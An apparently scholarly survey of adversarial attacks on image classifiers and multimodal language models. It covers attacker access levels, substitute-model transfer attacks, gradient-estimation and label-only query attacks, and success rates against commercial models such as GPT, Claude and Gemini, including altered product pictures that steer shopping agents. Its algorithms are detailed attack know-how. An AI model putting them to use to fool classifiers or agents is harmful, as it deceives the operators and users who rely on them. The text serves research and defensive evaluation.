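An attack described as "black-box" can still involve considerable access to the system, as research on cars shows. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues use the term for a setting in which the attacker owns a car of the same model as the victim's and has no prior knowledge of its lane-detection software. The researchers analysed the firmware of their Tesla and could observe both the camera image that entered the lane-detection module and the lane image that came out, which a driver cannot see. Without that access, an attacker could put markings on the road and watch whether the car swerves, but each test would take a lot of work and give only a crude result. The attack was still black-box with respect to the network, because the researchers did not use its gradients.

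Wang and colleagues also call their tests on commercial cars black-box, but their attacker gets no feedback while preparing the attack. They designed stickers using public models and then tested them against the cars, because they saw no effective general way to reverse-engineer these products. An owner who cannot inspect the car's software is somewhere between these two attackers, because they can drive past an altered sign and see whether the dashboard displays it. This gives label-only feedback, but slowly, since each query requires a drive past the sign.

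Antivirus software is closed, but anyone can buy it. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 11 real products, assuming that an attacker can submit files repeatedly and sees only whether the product flags each one. Most researchers would call this black-box with label-only feedback. In malware research, however, many "black-box" attacks rely on the detector's confidence score. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) criticizes this because products don't reveal the score, and uses the term "binary black-box" for an attacker who sees only the verdict. A black-box attack in malware research may therefore depend on information that a paying customer can't see.

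The antivirus case also blurs the line between having queries and having none, because malware writers can test files on their own copy of the product. Criminals have offered such testing as a service. AVCheck let customers try malware against many antivirus engines without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*. The US Department of Justice seized AVCheck's domain and three related ones on 27 May 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). So when a company sells the same model to everyone, a threat model with no queries is realistic only for attackers who don't know which product the victim uses or can't get a copy.

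A closed service built on a downloadable encoder is a grey-box case. An encoder is the early part of a network, which condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers. A developer can download a public encoder e and train a small private classifier h on top of it, making the whole network F(x) = h(e(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels combines how each pixel affects the encoder's output with how that output affects the loss. Anyone who has downloaded the encoder can compute the first, but the second depends on the private classifier. That classifier may take only one or two thousand numbers as input, compared with 150,528 pixel values for the whole network, so an attacker has much less left to guess.

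*A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) counts an attacker who knows the architecture or the weights of some layers as grey-box. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) adds that such attackers can use the known components to train better substitute models. The advantage shrinks if the developer has also adjusted the encoder's weights, because the downloaded copy is then only an approximation. The attacker also has to know which encoder the service uses. The same service is therefore a grey box to attackers who have identified the encoder and a black box to everyone else.

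A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides data even from the computer's owner. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs in an enclave on the attacker's own machine. Attacks on it are black-box because the weights are secret, but the attacker can send as many queries as the hardware allows, may see the score for every label, and has no operator to notice a million nearly identical images. The HEART Library's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, a guide for model testers, calls the number of queries the critical measure of a black-box evasion attack. For a model in an enclave, that number would mostly measure computing time. If the weights are hidden but the queries aren't limited, the attacker still has far more access to the model than the phisher does.

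*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" in an unusual way. It tests a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before passing it to a classifier. Its black-box attacker does not know that the defence exists but may use the classifier's gradients, which would usually count as white-box access to the classifier. The paper instead classifies attackers by their access to the defence. Its grey-box attacker can run images through the defence but cannot compute the defence's gradients, and its white-box attacker can also compute them.

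Räber and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) for their levels of attacker knowledge, but that paper calls an attacker who is unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge". They call this attacker "black-box", as does *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022). *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey, uses "gray-box" for an attacker who may know the model's architecture, parameters and training data but not its defence. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a black-box attacker knows neither the model nor the defence and can only send queries.

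Testing against an attacker who is unaware of a new defence shows whether the defence stops attacks prepared before it existed. But this attacker knows the classifier far better than an outsider would and does not try to get round the defence. The success rate from such a test is therefore not comparable with the rate for an attacker who is an antivirus customer, even if both papers call the attack black-box.

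### Secret models and models nobody understands

People also call a neural network a black box when nobody can explain in human terms why it gives a particular answer. This meaning is separate from how much access an attacker has. Someone who downloads an open-weight network can mount a white-box attack without understanding what any of its weights do, because computing a gradient requires only arithmetic. Conversely, a bank might screen loan applications with a secret ten-line rule. Its staff would understand the rule completely, but an applicant who sees only acceptances and refusals would have to attack it as a black box.

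### Access levels in practice

The table is ordered roughly from most access to least. An attacker at any level may also have their own data or models, which can partly make up for limited access to the target.

| Access level | What the attacker sees | A deployment that fits |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights, gradients and all outputs | A product that runs a published open-weight model unchanged |
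| Grey-box, some weights known | Gradients through the public part, and the service's answers | A closed service built on a downloadable encoder |
| Black-box, all scores, unlimited queries | The confidence for every label, as often as the attacker likes | A model in a secure enclave on the attacker's machine |
| Black-box, top scores, limited queries | The most likely labels and their confidence | A cloud service that labels images for a fee |
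| Black-box, label only | The answer alone | Antivirus software that the attacker has bought; a face check that returns "match" or "no match" |
| Black-box, unclear or delayed feedback | Indirect signs, such as a blocked page or an unpaid claim | A phishing detector that feeds a blocklist; an insurer's image check |
| Black-box, no queries | Nothing before the final attempt | A company's private malware filter; a model of car that the attacker cannot test |

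## Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker who cannot see the target's weights can still use white-box methods on a substitute model of their own. In a transfer attack, they build an adversarial example against the substitute, where they can compute every gradient, and then send it to the target. This works because an image altered to fool one network sometimes fools others too, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013. The attacker may train the substitute on the target's own answers, train it on data from elsewhere, or download it. Reported success rates run from a few per cent to more than 95 per cent, and much of the difference comes from the task, the size of the change to the input and what the researchers counted as a success.

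### Training a substitute on the target's answers

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues gave the first practical demonstration of a substitute-model attack, against a deep network on someone else's server. The attacker knew neither the network's architecture nor its training data and saw only the label the network assigned to each input.

The obvious approach is to send the target a huge number of inputs and train a network on its answers. But even if every pixel in a 28-by-28 picture could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power 784 possible pictures. When the researchers tried random noise as input, the substitute did not learn to imitate the target. They therefore used the half-trained substitute to choose the next queries:

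1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten pictures of each handwritten digit.
2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute on the labelled pictures.
4. Make a slightly altered copy of every picture, moving each pixel in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, and add the copies to the set.
5. Go back to step 2 with the larger set, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.
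6. Build adversarial examples on the finished substitute and send them to the target.

The formula for the copies in step 4 is

x′ = x + λ · sign(J(x)[y]).

J is the substitute's Jacobian, a table of how much each output probability would change if each pixel changed slightly. J(x)[y] is the row for y, the label that the target gave to x, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The copies lie where the substitute's output is changing quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the boundaries between digits. The formula resembles the fast gradient sign method, but the copies do not have to fool a model.

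Each round adds one copy of every picture, so the set doubles. With n starting pictures, ρ rounds take n × 2^ρ queries in total. A set of 100 therefore grows to 6,400 after six rounds, which matches the number in the paper.

The main target was MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained networks on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and could query the resulting network, which was 94.97 per cent accurate, but could not see its weights. Their best substitute started from 150 other MNIST digits and, by the doubling rule, took 9,600 queries. The MetaMind network misread 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples built from this substitute. Another substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and took 6,400 queries, and the network misread 78.72 per cent of its adversarial examples. The researchers then attacked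 models that Amazon's and Google's services had trained on the same MNIST digits. With a one-layer substitute and only 800 queries for each model, they got Amazon's to misread 96.19 per cent of the adversarial examples and Google's to misread 88.94 per cent.

The attacker can reduce the number of queries in later rounds by copying only 400 randomly chosen pictures per round after the third. Six rounds then take 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. Success against Amazon and Google stayed above 91 per cent when the attack combined this limit with a step that periodically changed direction.

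These were easy targets, though. The models sorted small grey pictures into ten classes, and the attacker could change each pixel by 30 per cent of the range from black to white. Amazon's model was a one-layer classifier, not a deep network, and it misread about 8 per cent of the digits before anyone altered them. The researchers had also set up all three models through their own accounts. The experiment is good evidence that an outsider can succeed using only the labels a model returns, but weak evidence that the attack would work on models that companies build for their own products.

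A substitute could be inaccurate and still produce successful attacks. The two used against MetaMind classified only 81 and 67 per cent of ordinary digits correctly. In a test with 43 kinds of traffic sign, the least accurate of three substitutes worked about as well as the other two, or better. Architecture mattered more than accuracy, although the paper calls its effect limited. Against a digit network that the researchers had trained themselves, attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the substitute had the same architecture. The rate was 61 to 66 per cent for other substitutes with convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, and 43 to 54 per cent for those without them.

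An attack that uses a substitute's gradient can succeed more often than one that uses the target's own. Some defences flatten the network's gradient around ordinary inputs but leave its decision boundaries close to those inputs, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. The flattened gradient gives a white-box attacker little guidance, but a substitute's gradient is still useful. The researchers trained a digit network on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method fooled it 10 per cent of the time when they used its own gradient and 39 per cent of the time when they used a substitute's. Anyone with the weights can also train a substitute, so the 10 per cent figure reflects a poor choice of attack and is little evidence of the network's safety. Training with a budget of 0.3 did improve the network's robustness,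 cutting the substitute attack's success rate to 1.3 per cent.

### Why the examples transfer

The simplest explanation is that models trained for the same task have similar decision boundaries. In most of Papernot and colleagues' tests on digits, the substitute and the target agreed on 77 to 83 per cent of ordinary pictures after ten rounds. But models that agree on ordinary pictures can still respond differently to a small change, so the researchers also compared gradients.

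For 10,000 digits, researchers recorded whether the loss would rise or fall as each pixel became brighter (the sign of the gradient), in both the substitute and the target. If the two gradients were unrelated, their signs would match only as often as chance predicts. A standard test of independence gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for the various substitutes, compared with 596 for random signs. The matches were concentrated in the middle of the picture, where the digit is, and became more frequent as training went on. The test establishes that the gradients are related, but the size of the score does not predict how well attacks transfer, since those made with the lowest-scoring substitute transferred best.

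The one-layer model of cats and dogs from earlier shows how much agreement an attacker needs. With full knowledge of the weights, a change of 1/255 per pixel value moved the score by 5.9, from −2.95 to +2.95. Suppose that the attacker instead takes the signs of the weights from a substitute, and that a share p of them is right. The right ones push the score up and the wrong ones push it down, so the score moves by

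(2p − 1) × 5.9.

If p is 0.5, the substitute is no better than a coin toss and the score does not change. If p is 0.6, the score rises by about 1.2, and the model is still 85 per cent confident in "dog". But at the same p, an attacker who may change each value by 5/255 can raise the score by the full 5.9. Modest agreement can therefore be enough if the attacker is allowed a larger change than a white-box attacker would need.

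Later theory often starts from this alignment. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites work that relates transfer to gradient similarity and model smoothness. It also proves that its method of matching the parts of two images beats uniform matching if the matches that help on the substitute also help on the target. That condition assumes much of what a theory of transfer would have to explain.

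One possible reason for the alignment is that photographs contain patterns, such as a faint texture in an animal's fur, that help to identify an object but that a small change can erase or imitate. Networks that learn from similar photographs may rely on the same patterns, so a change that imitates one pattern could mislead all the networks.

Products may also share components. Many multimodal models, which are language models that accept pictures as well as text, use a pre-trained image encoder such as CLIP. A substitute with the same encoder as the target gives the attacker the grey-box advantage described earlier. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish enough about their models for outsiders to check whether they share an encoder with a substitute. Open models allow a partial test. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment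 for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, using three versions of CLIP as substitutes. Their attack succeeded 57 to 87 per cent of the time on five open models and 28 per cent on a sixth, Gemma 3. The six models use encoders from several families, so an identical encoder is probably not necessary, but the Gemma result suggests that the choice of encoder can matter a great deal.

### Lower success on commercial services

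By 2022, researchers had many rules of thumb about which substitutes and attacks transfer best, nearly all from laboratory models. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested these rules on four image services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They combined different substitute architectures, depths, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings. They altered 200 pictures in each setting, producing 36,000 altered pictures for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female.

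On the object task, the average success rate was 23.2 per cent against Google, 19.3 per cent against Baidu, 7.1 per cent against Amazon and 6.4 per cent against Alibaba. On faces, the averages were between 3 and 12 per cent, depending on the service and whether the picture showed a man or a woman. Google did not offer the face task.

These averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, and a skilled one would do better. They are also a poor way to rank the services, because each service returns several labels from its own large vocabulary, and the researchers had to decide by hand which labels were correct for each picture. They ignored labels below 50 per cent confidence on Google and Amazon, but below 10 per cent on Alibaba and Baidu.

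Several of the rules of thumb failed. One laboratory study had found that attacks built on VGG, an older image network, transferred much better than others, but Mao and colleagues found no architecture that was best overall. Simpler substitutes were not reliably better either. With object images, pre-training the substitute on a larger dataset made untargeted attacks slightly less successful and targeted attacks slightly more successful. If transfer depended only on how similar two models are, both success rates should have moved in the same direction.

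The attacker's choice of algorithm mattered more than any other choice. The single-step fast gradient sign method transferred better than projected gradient descent, which is much stronger when the attacker has the model's weights. Attacks that search for the smallest successful change had the lowest untargeted success rates. Biggio and colleagues had warned in 2013 that an input that barely crosses a decision boundary is fragile, and the boundary will be in a slightly different place on another model. Consistent with this, success rose with the substitute's confidence in the wrong label, measured as the gap in probability between that label and the next most likely one.

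The more worrying result for readers of such studies is that plain noise succeeded much more often than the average real attack on every service. The researchers raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 at random, without using a gradient, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the substitute. The noisy pictures succeeded 39.1 per cent of the time against Google, 36.7 per cent against Baidu, 25.4 per cent against Alibaba and 16.5 per cent against Amazon.

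The noise did so well because it changed every pixel by the full budget. A limit of 0.1 on the change to any pixel allows an attack to alter one pixel by that much, or all of them. The Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) distinguishes these cases, and its correlation with untargeted success was above 0.8. Some apparent transfer at large budgets may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to a badly degraded picture. A random-noise control with the same budget would show how much. Qian and Kang included one in their shopping tests, where the budget was only 8/255. Random noise made one agent choose the expensive item only 7 per cent of the time, so noise explains very little of that attack's success.

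### An attacker with different data

Mao and colleagues concluded that finding a good substitute takes trial and error, which requires some feedback from the target. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who gets no feedback and has only one attempt. Its example is hospital software that judges pain from a patient's face. Someone who wants to fool the software into supporting a prescription could collect pictures of faces, but could not test them on it and would not know how the hospital divides pain into categories.

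Earlier studies usually trained the substitute and the target on exactly the same data. Richards and colleagues instead varied how many classes the two networks shared, and how many training images they shared within those classes. They gave both networks the same architecture, which favours the attacker, and allowed a large perturbation budget of 0.3. They measured success as the fall in the target's accuracy.

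If networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same pictures, attacks should succeed more often as the substitute and the target share more training pictures. In the correlations below, 1 means that the success rate rises with the overlap in a straight line, and a negative value means that it tends to fall as the overlap grows.

| Image collection | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
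|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Sharing images with the target clearly helped the attacker on the two datasets with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, attackers who shared more images tended to do worse, and the researchers could not explain why. There were odd exceptions even where the overall trend was as expected. On Mini-ImageNet, an attacker who shared half the classes and three quarters of the images lowered the target's accuracy by 35 percentage points, more than attackers who shared slightly more or slightly less.

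Success also varied more between runs when the overlap was small. This matters to an attacker with a single attempt, because a failure may alert the operator. Richards and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by hiding a random selection of the substitute's classes, computing the change to the image, and averaging over 100 selections. The attack then depended very little on which classes the target used. An attacker could estimate a lower bound on success beforehand by training two networks that share few classes and no images, then using one as the substitute to attack the other.

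In the experiments, when the attacker and the defender both trained their networks on adversarial examples, the target was often less accurate under attack than an ordinary network would have been, by up to 5.9 points. The harm was greatest when the two networks shared few classes. The researchers suggest that the training had prepared the target for attacks based on its own data and classes, while the actual attack was based on different ones.

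### Using several substitutes

A gradient computed on a substitute contains a part that other models share and a part peculiar to that substitute. Suppose that the gradient of substitute i is gᵢ = c + rᵢ, where c is the shared part and rᵢ the rest. The average over M substitutes is

c + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M)/M.

Averaging over M substitutes leaves the part they share at its full size. The parts peculiar to each substitute partly cancel if they are unrelated and about equally large, and what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. An attacker therefore has reason to use several substitutes at once, preferably dissimilar ones, because the errors of closely related models will not cancel.

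Qian and Kang's shopping experiment shows the effect. With one open model as the substitute, their altered product pictures made GPT-4o choose the expensive item in 13 per cent of scenarios, fewer than with the plain "Best Deal" label. Adding a second open model raised the figure to 41 per cent. It also raised success from 11 to 39 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 9 to 35 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second model made little difference against an agent built on the first, raising success from 76 to 82 per cent. This is what one would expect if most of the single-model attack's strength came from peculiarities of that model.

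When Yuan and colleagues reduced the number of substitute models from three versions of CLIP to one, the attack's success rate fell from 44.5 to 6 per cent on GPT-5.4, from 76.8 to 23 per cent on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8 to 14 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash.

The benefit of adding substitutes may level off quickly. Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both tested three older attacks on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One study used three substitutes and the other used five, but their success rates differed by less than three percentage points in every case. The two extra substitutes seem to have added almost nothing for those attacks, although the comparison is rough because the studies worded their requests to the models differently.

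Many-step attacks now transfer well, although Mao and colleagues had found that a single step worked better. Using several substitutes may also explain this difference, because extra steps on one substitute may mostly exploit that model's peculiarities. With three substitutes, Yuan and colleagues found that average success on three commercial models rose from 29 per cent after 50 steps to 60 per cent after 300.

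### Commercial multimodal models in 2026

Current attacks on multimodal models do not aim at a label. The attacker chooses a source picture and an unrelated target picture, and tries to make the model describe the source as if it were the target. Jia and colleagues did this with five open models: three versions of CLIP, another image encoder called DINOv2, and a small multimodal model. In simplified form, the attack looks for the change η that minimises

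D₁(f₁(x + η), f₁(t)) + … + D₅(f₅(x + η), f₅(t)), with ‖η‖∞ ≤ 16/255.

Here x is the source picture, t is the target picture, fᵢ is the output of encoder i, and Dᵢ measures how far apart two such outputs are. Each encoder produces a summary of the whole picture and a description of each small patch, and the attack matches both to the target's. It also varies brightness and colour balance as it runs, so that the result depends less on exact pixel values. The attacker then sends the finished picture to the commercial model and asks for a description of at most 25 words.

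The budget of 16/255 lets each pixel value change by up to about 6 per cent of its range. That is around a fifth of what Papernot and colleagues allowed for digits, but twice the budget in the shopping study. The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of six commercial models, and on five newer ones in August 2026.

| Company | Main test, success in per cent | August 2026, success in per cent |
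|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2; GPT-5.5: 69.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7; GPT-5.6 Terra: 59.6; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4; Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2 | Claude Opus 5: 75.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2 |
| Mean | 75.0 | 66.7 |

The lower mean in August is weak evidence that newer models are safer, because three of the five newer models came from OpenAI, whose models were the hardest to fool in both tests. If each company counts equally, the mean falls only from 75.0 to 71.9 per cent. Google's newer model was also slightly easier to fool than its older ones.

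The August result is still the better estimate of what an attacker could do to an unfamiliar model. Jia and colleagues chose some of the attack's settings by comparing success rates on the six models in the main test, which indirectly tuned the attack to those models. Success also varied with the sample, averaging 85.5 per cent across the six models on the 100 pairs used for such comparisons, more than ten points higher than on the full 1,000.

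A low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak. The best older method in the August test fooled GPT-5.6 Luna 25 per cent of the time, less than half the new method's rate. A company that tested its model with only the older method would have badly underestimated the risk. Extra reasoning does not seem to help the models resist attacks. Yuan and colleagues found nearly the same attack success rates with and without it on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, presumably because the model reasons from a picture it has already misread.

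Success depends heavily on the size of the budget. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on those three models, average success was 4 per cent at a budget of 4/255, 28 per cent at 8/255, 60 per cent at 16/255 and 80 per cent at 32/255. A success rate for a "small" or "invisible" change therefore means little unless the budget is given too.

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five open models, the same budget and a similar test. This makes the newest methods easier to compare, but much of the evidence therefore comes from one task, describing photographs. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether their attack still works when a user asks a specific question about the picture, and did not design it for screenshots full of text. Fooling a model also does not guarantee fooling a product,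 as the mostly unsuccessful attacks using stickers on road signs showed.

### What counts as a success

A picture can be described correctly in many ways, so these studies need a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. The commercial model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and another model, GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as a success.

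Yuan and colleagues published the judge's instructions and repeated their analysis with other thresholds. The figures below all come from the same attack.

| Threshold | Judge's instructions for scores around this level | GPT-5.4, per cent | Claude Opus 4.6, per cent | Gemini 3 Flash, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Related, but not highly similar | 75.4 | 94.2 | 84.4 |
| 0.5 | Same subject, with a different perspective or missing details | 44.5 | 76.8 | 50.8 |
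| 0.7 | Same subject, same core meaning | 26.8 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.9 | Between highly related and nearly identical | 3.8 | 12.1 | 4.0 |

Across all the commercial models tested, including versions with extra reasoning, the success rate at a similarity threshold of 0.9 ranged from about 3 to 15 per cent. Jia and colleagues' 75.0 per cent would surely also fall a long way at that threshold, since their average similarity score was only 0.60.

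The threshold of 0.9 is too strict for most purposes. If the source picture shows a cat and the model's output describes a man skiing, the attack has worked, even if the target picture showed two men and a chairlift. But a threshold of 0.3 can be far too lenient. At that threshold, four older attacks that almost never worked on other models scored 54 to 68 per cent on Gemma 3, and at most 11 per cent on any other open model. Something about Gemma's descriptions evidently leads the judge to rate unrelated pictures as similar.

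At a similarity threshold of 0.5, chance matches are rare on the commercial models. Two weak attacks in Jia and colleagues' main test averaged only 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also checked their results without similarity scores, by taking up to three main nouns from the description of the target picture and looking for them in the description of the altered one. Most of the nouns appeared in 52 per cent of cases for GPT-5.4, 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, close to or somewhat above the rates at 0.5. All of them appeared in only 20 to 28 per cent. An attacker may need only to make the model name the wrong subject for a banned picture to pass as harmless, but would succeed much less often at producing a particular false description.

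## Attacks that learn from the target's answers

If an altered picture fails to fool the target, the attacker can often send another. In a query attack, a program sends the target a series of slightly different inputs and uses the answers to choose later inputs. The attacker needs no substitute model, training data or knowledge of the architecture, but must send from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands of queries per picture, depending on the method and on how much each answer reveals.

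### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns its confidence in every label, the attacker can compute the loss L for any input. Computing the gradient would require the weights, but the attacker can measure it one pixel value at a time. They raise value i by a small amount h, lower it by h, and compare the two losses:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a picture with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per value, so one gradient for a picture with 150,528 values requires 301,056 queries. At ten queries a second, that takes more than eight hours, and projected gradient descent needs a new gradient at every step.

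The first attack of this kind worked through the input values one by one, according to Suya and colleagues, and most later ones have tried to get a useful estimate of the gradient with fewer queries. One way is to change all the values at once, along a random pattern u. Two queries then give the slope of the loss along u. The attacker repeats this for k random patterns, multiplies each pattern by its slope and averages the results. The slope is positive when a pattern points partly along the gradient and negative when it points partly against it, so the average leans towards the gradient.

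An attack can succeed even when its estimates of the slopes are only slightly better than chance. In the one-layer model of cats and dogs, the true slope for each of the n pixel values is about √(k/n) times as large as the typical error in its estimate, where k is the number of patterns. With 365 patterns, this ratio is 0.05, and the attacker gets the sign right for only about 52 per cent of the values. Changing each value by 0.05 would move the score by 75 if every sign were right, but changing the answer takes only 2.95. With 52 per cent of the signs right, the score moves by (2 × 0.52 − 1) × 75, or about 3, so the attack succeeds after roughly 730 queries instead of 301,056.

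Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can reduce the number of queries further by estimating a coarse pattern and enlarging it to cover the whole picture. A pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has only 3,072 values to estimate.

### Random search

Attackers can also use random search, which needs no gradient. The attacker makes a random change to the picture and keeps it only if the model's confidence in the correct label falls. SimBA, an early attack of this type, adds or subtracts one randomly chosen pattern at a time. Square Attack places coloured squares of various sizes on the picture.

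Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, compared Square Attack and SimBA with their own method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries per photograph. Square Attack fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, on 99.6 per cent of the photographs, with a median of 31 queries per success. It fooled a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on 99.9 per cent, with a median of 102. SimBA's medians for the same two networks were 1,021 and 690, and it failed on 15 to 20 per cent of the photographs.

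The median was 31 queries, but the average in the same experiment was 221. On the hardest 5 per cent of the photographs, Square Attack needed 2,779 queries on average. The median is therefore the relevant figure for an attacker who can choose among many pictures, but one who must get a particular picture past the model may need far more queries.

Krone and colleagues cut the average number of queries for the hardest photographs to 2,069 by learning more from each answer. Between queries, their program trains a very small network to predict how well a given change will work, and uses the predictions to choose what to try next. The method did not help with easy photographs against Inception-v3, where the median was 66 queries, about twice that of Square Attack.

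Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on adversarial examples, affected success rates much more than the choice of attack did. Against one of the most robust public models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the new method succeeded on only 18 of 100 pictures at a budget of 8/255. Projected gradient descent, with full access to the weights and up to 10,000 steps, also succeeded on 18. The similar results suggest that the model's resistance does not depend on hiding its gradients, although the exact tie means little with so few pictures.

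The number of queries can mean the number of pictures or the number of calls to the model. When the program sent pictures to a CIFAR-10 model one at a time, it needed 107 on average. When it sent them in batches of 64, it needed only 13 batches, but these contained about 830 pictures. Sending pictures one at a time costs less if a service charges per picture, while batches are better if it limits the number of calls.

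### Finding the boundary with labels alone

If the target returns only a label, most small changes to an input don't change that label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. Labels become informative at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can switch the label. Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and move it towards the original.

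For example, suppose a model takes only two input values, a and b, and outputs "dog" if 3a + 4b is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. The attacker does not know this rule. Their original input is (0, 0), which is a cat, and they have found that the model classifies (4, 0) as a dog.

1. The attacker searches the line between the two points by halving it. The model calls (2, 0) a dog, (1, 0) a cat, (1.5, 0) a cat and (1.75, 0) a dog. Each answer halves the stretch that must contain the boundary. After ten queries the stretch is 1/1,024 of the original length, and the attacker knows that the boundary is at about (1.667, 0).
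2. From there the attacker takes four small steps. A step to the right or up gives "dog", and a step to the left or down gives "cat". Adding the steps that gave "dog" and subtracting the ones that gave "cat" produces a direction that points equally right and up.
3. The attacker goes back to the original input and searches along this new direction. Ten more queries find the boundary at about (0.714, 0.714).

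The first boundary point is 1.667 away from the original input, and the second is 1.01. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), at a distance of 1, so after 24 queries the attack has found almost the smallest change that works.

*Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the general formula for the second step. The attacker tries many random steps u from the boundary point and averages φ·u, where φ is +1 if the model errs after the step and −1 if it does not. In a picture with 150,528 values, four steps would reveal almost nothing, so the attacker has to use many more. The boundary is also curved, so the attacker has to repeat the whole cycle. Boundary Attack, the first label-only method of this kind, followed a random path and needed more than 100,000 queries to find very small changes to ImageNet pictures. Later methods need between a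 tenth and a thousandth as many.

### Flipping signs in blocks

Boundary Attack and its successors try to find the smallest change that fools the network. The task is easier when the attacker only has to keep the change within a fixed limit. Suya and colleagues found that methods that don't estimate gradients tend to work better in this case, especially when the limit applies to the change in each pixel value.

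RayS, one such method, considers only patterns that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount r. It starts by moving every value up and finds the smallest r at which the model errs. It then flips the direction in one half of the picture and queries the model once at the current r. If the model still errs, RayS looks for a smaller r. If not, it undoes the flip. After the halves it tries quarters, eighths and so on, until r is within the budget.

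Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, proved that this search approaches the white-box fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel according to the sign of its gradient. If d is the pattern of plus and minus ones that the search ends with, then

sign(∇L) · d ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G) × (1 − ϖ).

The left side is the number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones. ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the gradient's entries, G is an upper limit on the size of any entry, and ϖ measures the total error from choosing the wrong blocks during the search. If all entries had size G and the search made no errors, every sign would be right. If the average size were a tenth of G, still with no search errors, at least 55 per cent of the signs would be right.

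The theorem explains how labels alone can replace a gradient, and why the order of the search matters. By the paper's formula, purely random guessing could take about 15 trillion guesses to have a 50% chance of roughly matching the gradient of a 32-by-32 picture. The theorem does not establish that the errors are small in practice, and the fast gradient sign method is itself a fairly weak attack.

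Liu and colleagues used the analysis to design a faster attack. It starts from a pattern based on the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail, which can be computed without querying the network. On ResNet-50, a standard network, this starting pattern caused an error at an average change of 0.078 per pixel value, compared with 0.518 for the RayS starting pattern. The search then flips whole patches of the pattern rather than parts of them.

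The table shows how often four label-only attacks fooled ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 0.05. ADBA refines RayS, and HopSkipJumpAttack estimates a direction from random steps, as in the two-value example.

| Query limit | HopSkipJumpAttack, per cent | RayS, per cent | ADBA, per cent | Liu and colleagues, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
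| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 3,000 | 23.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
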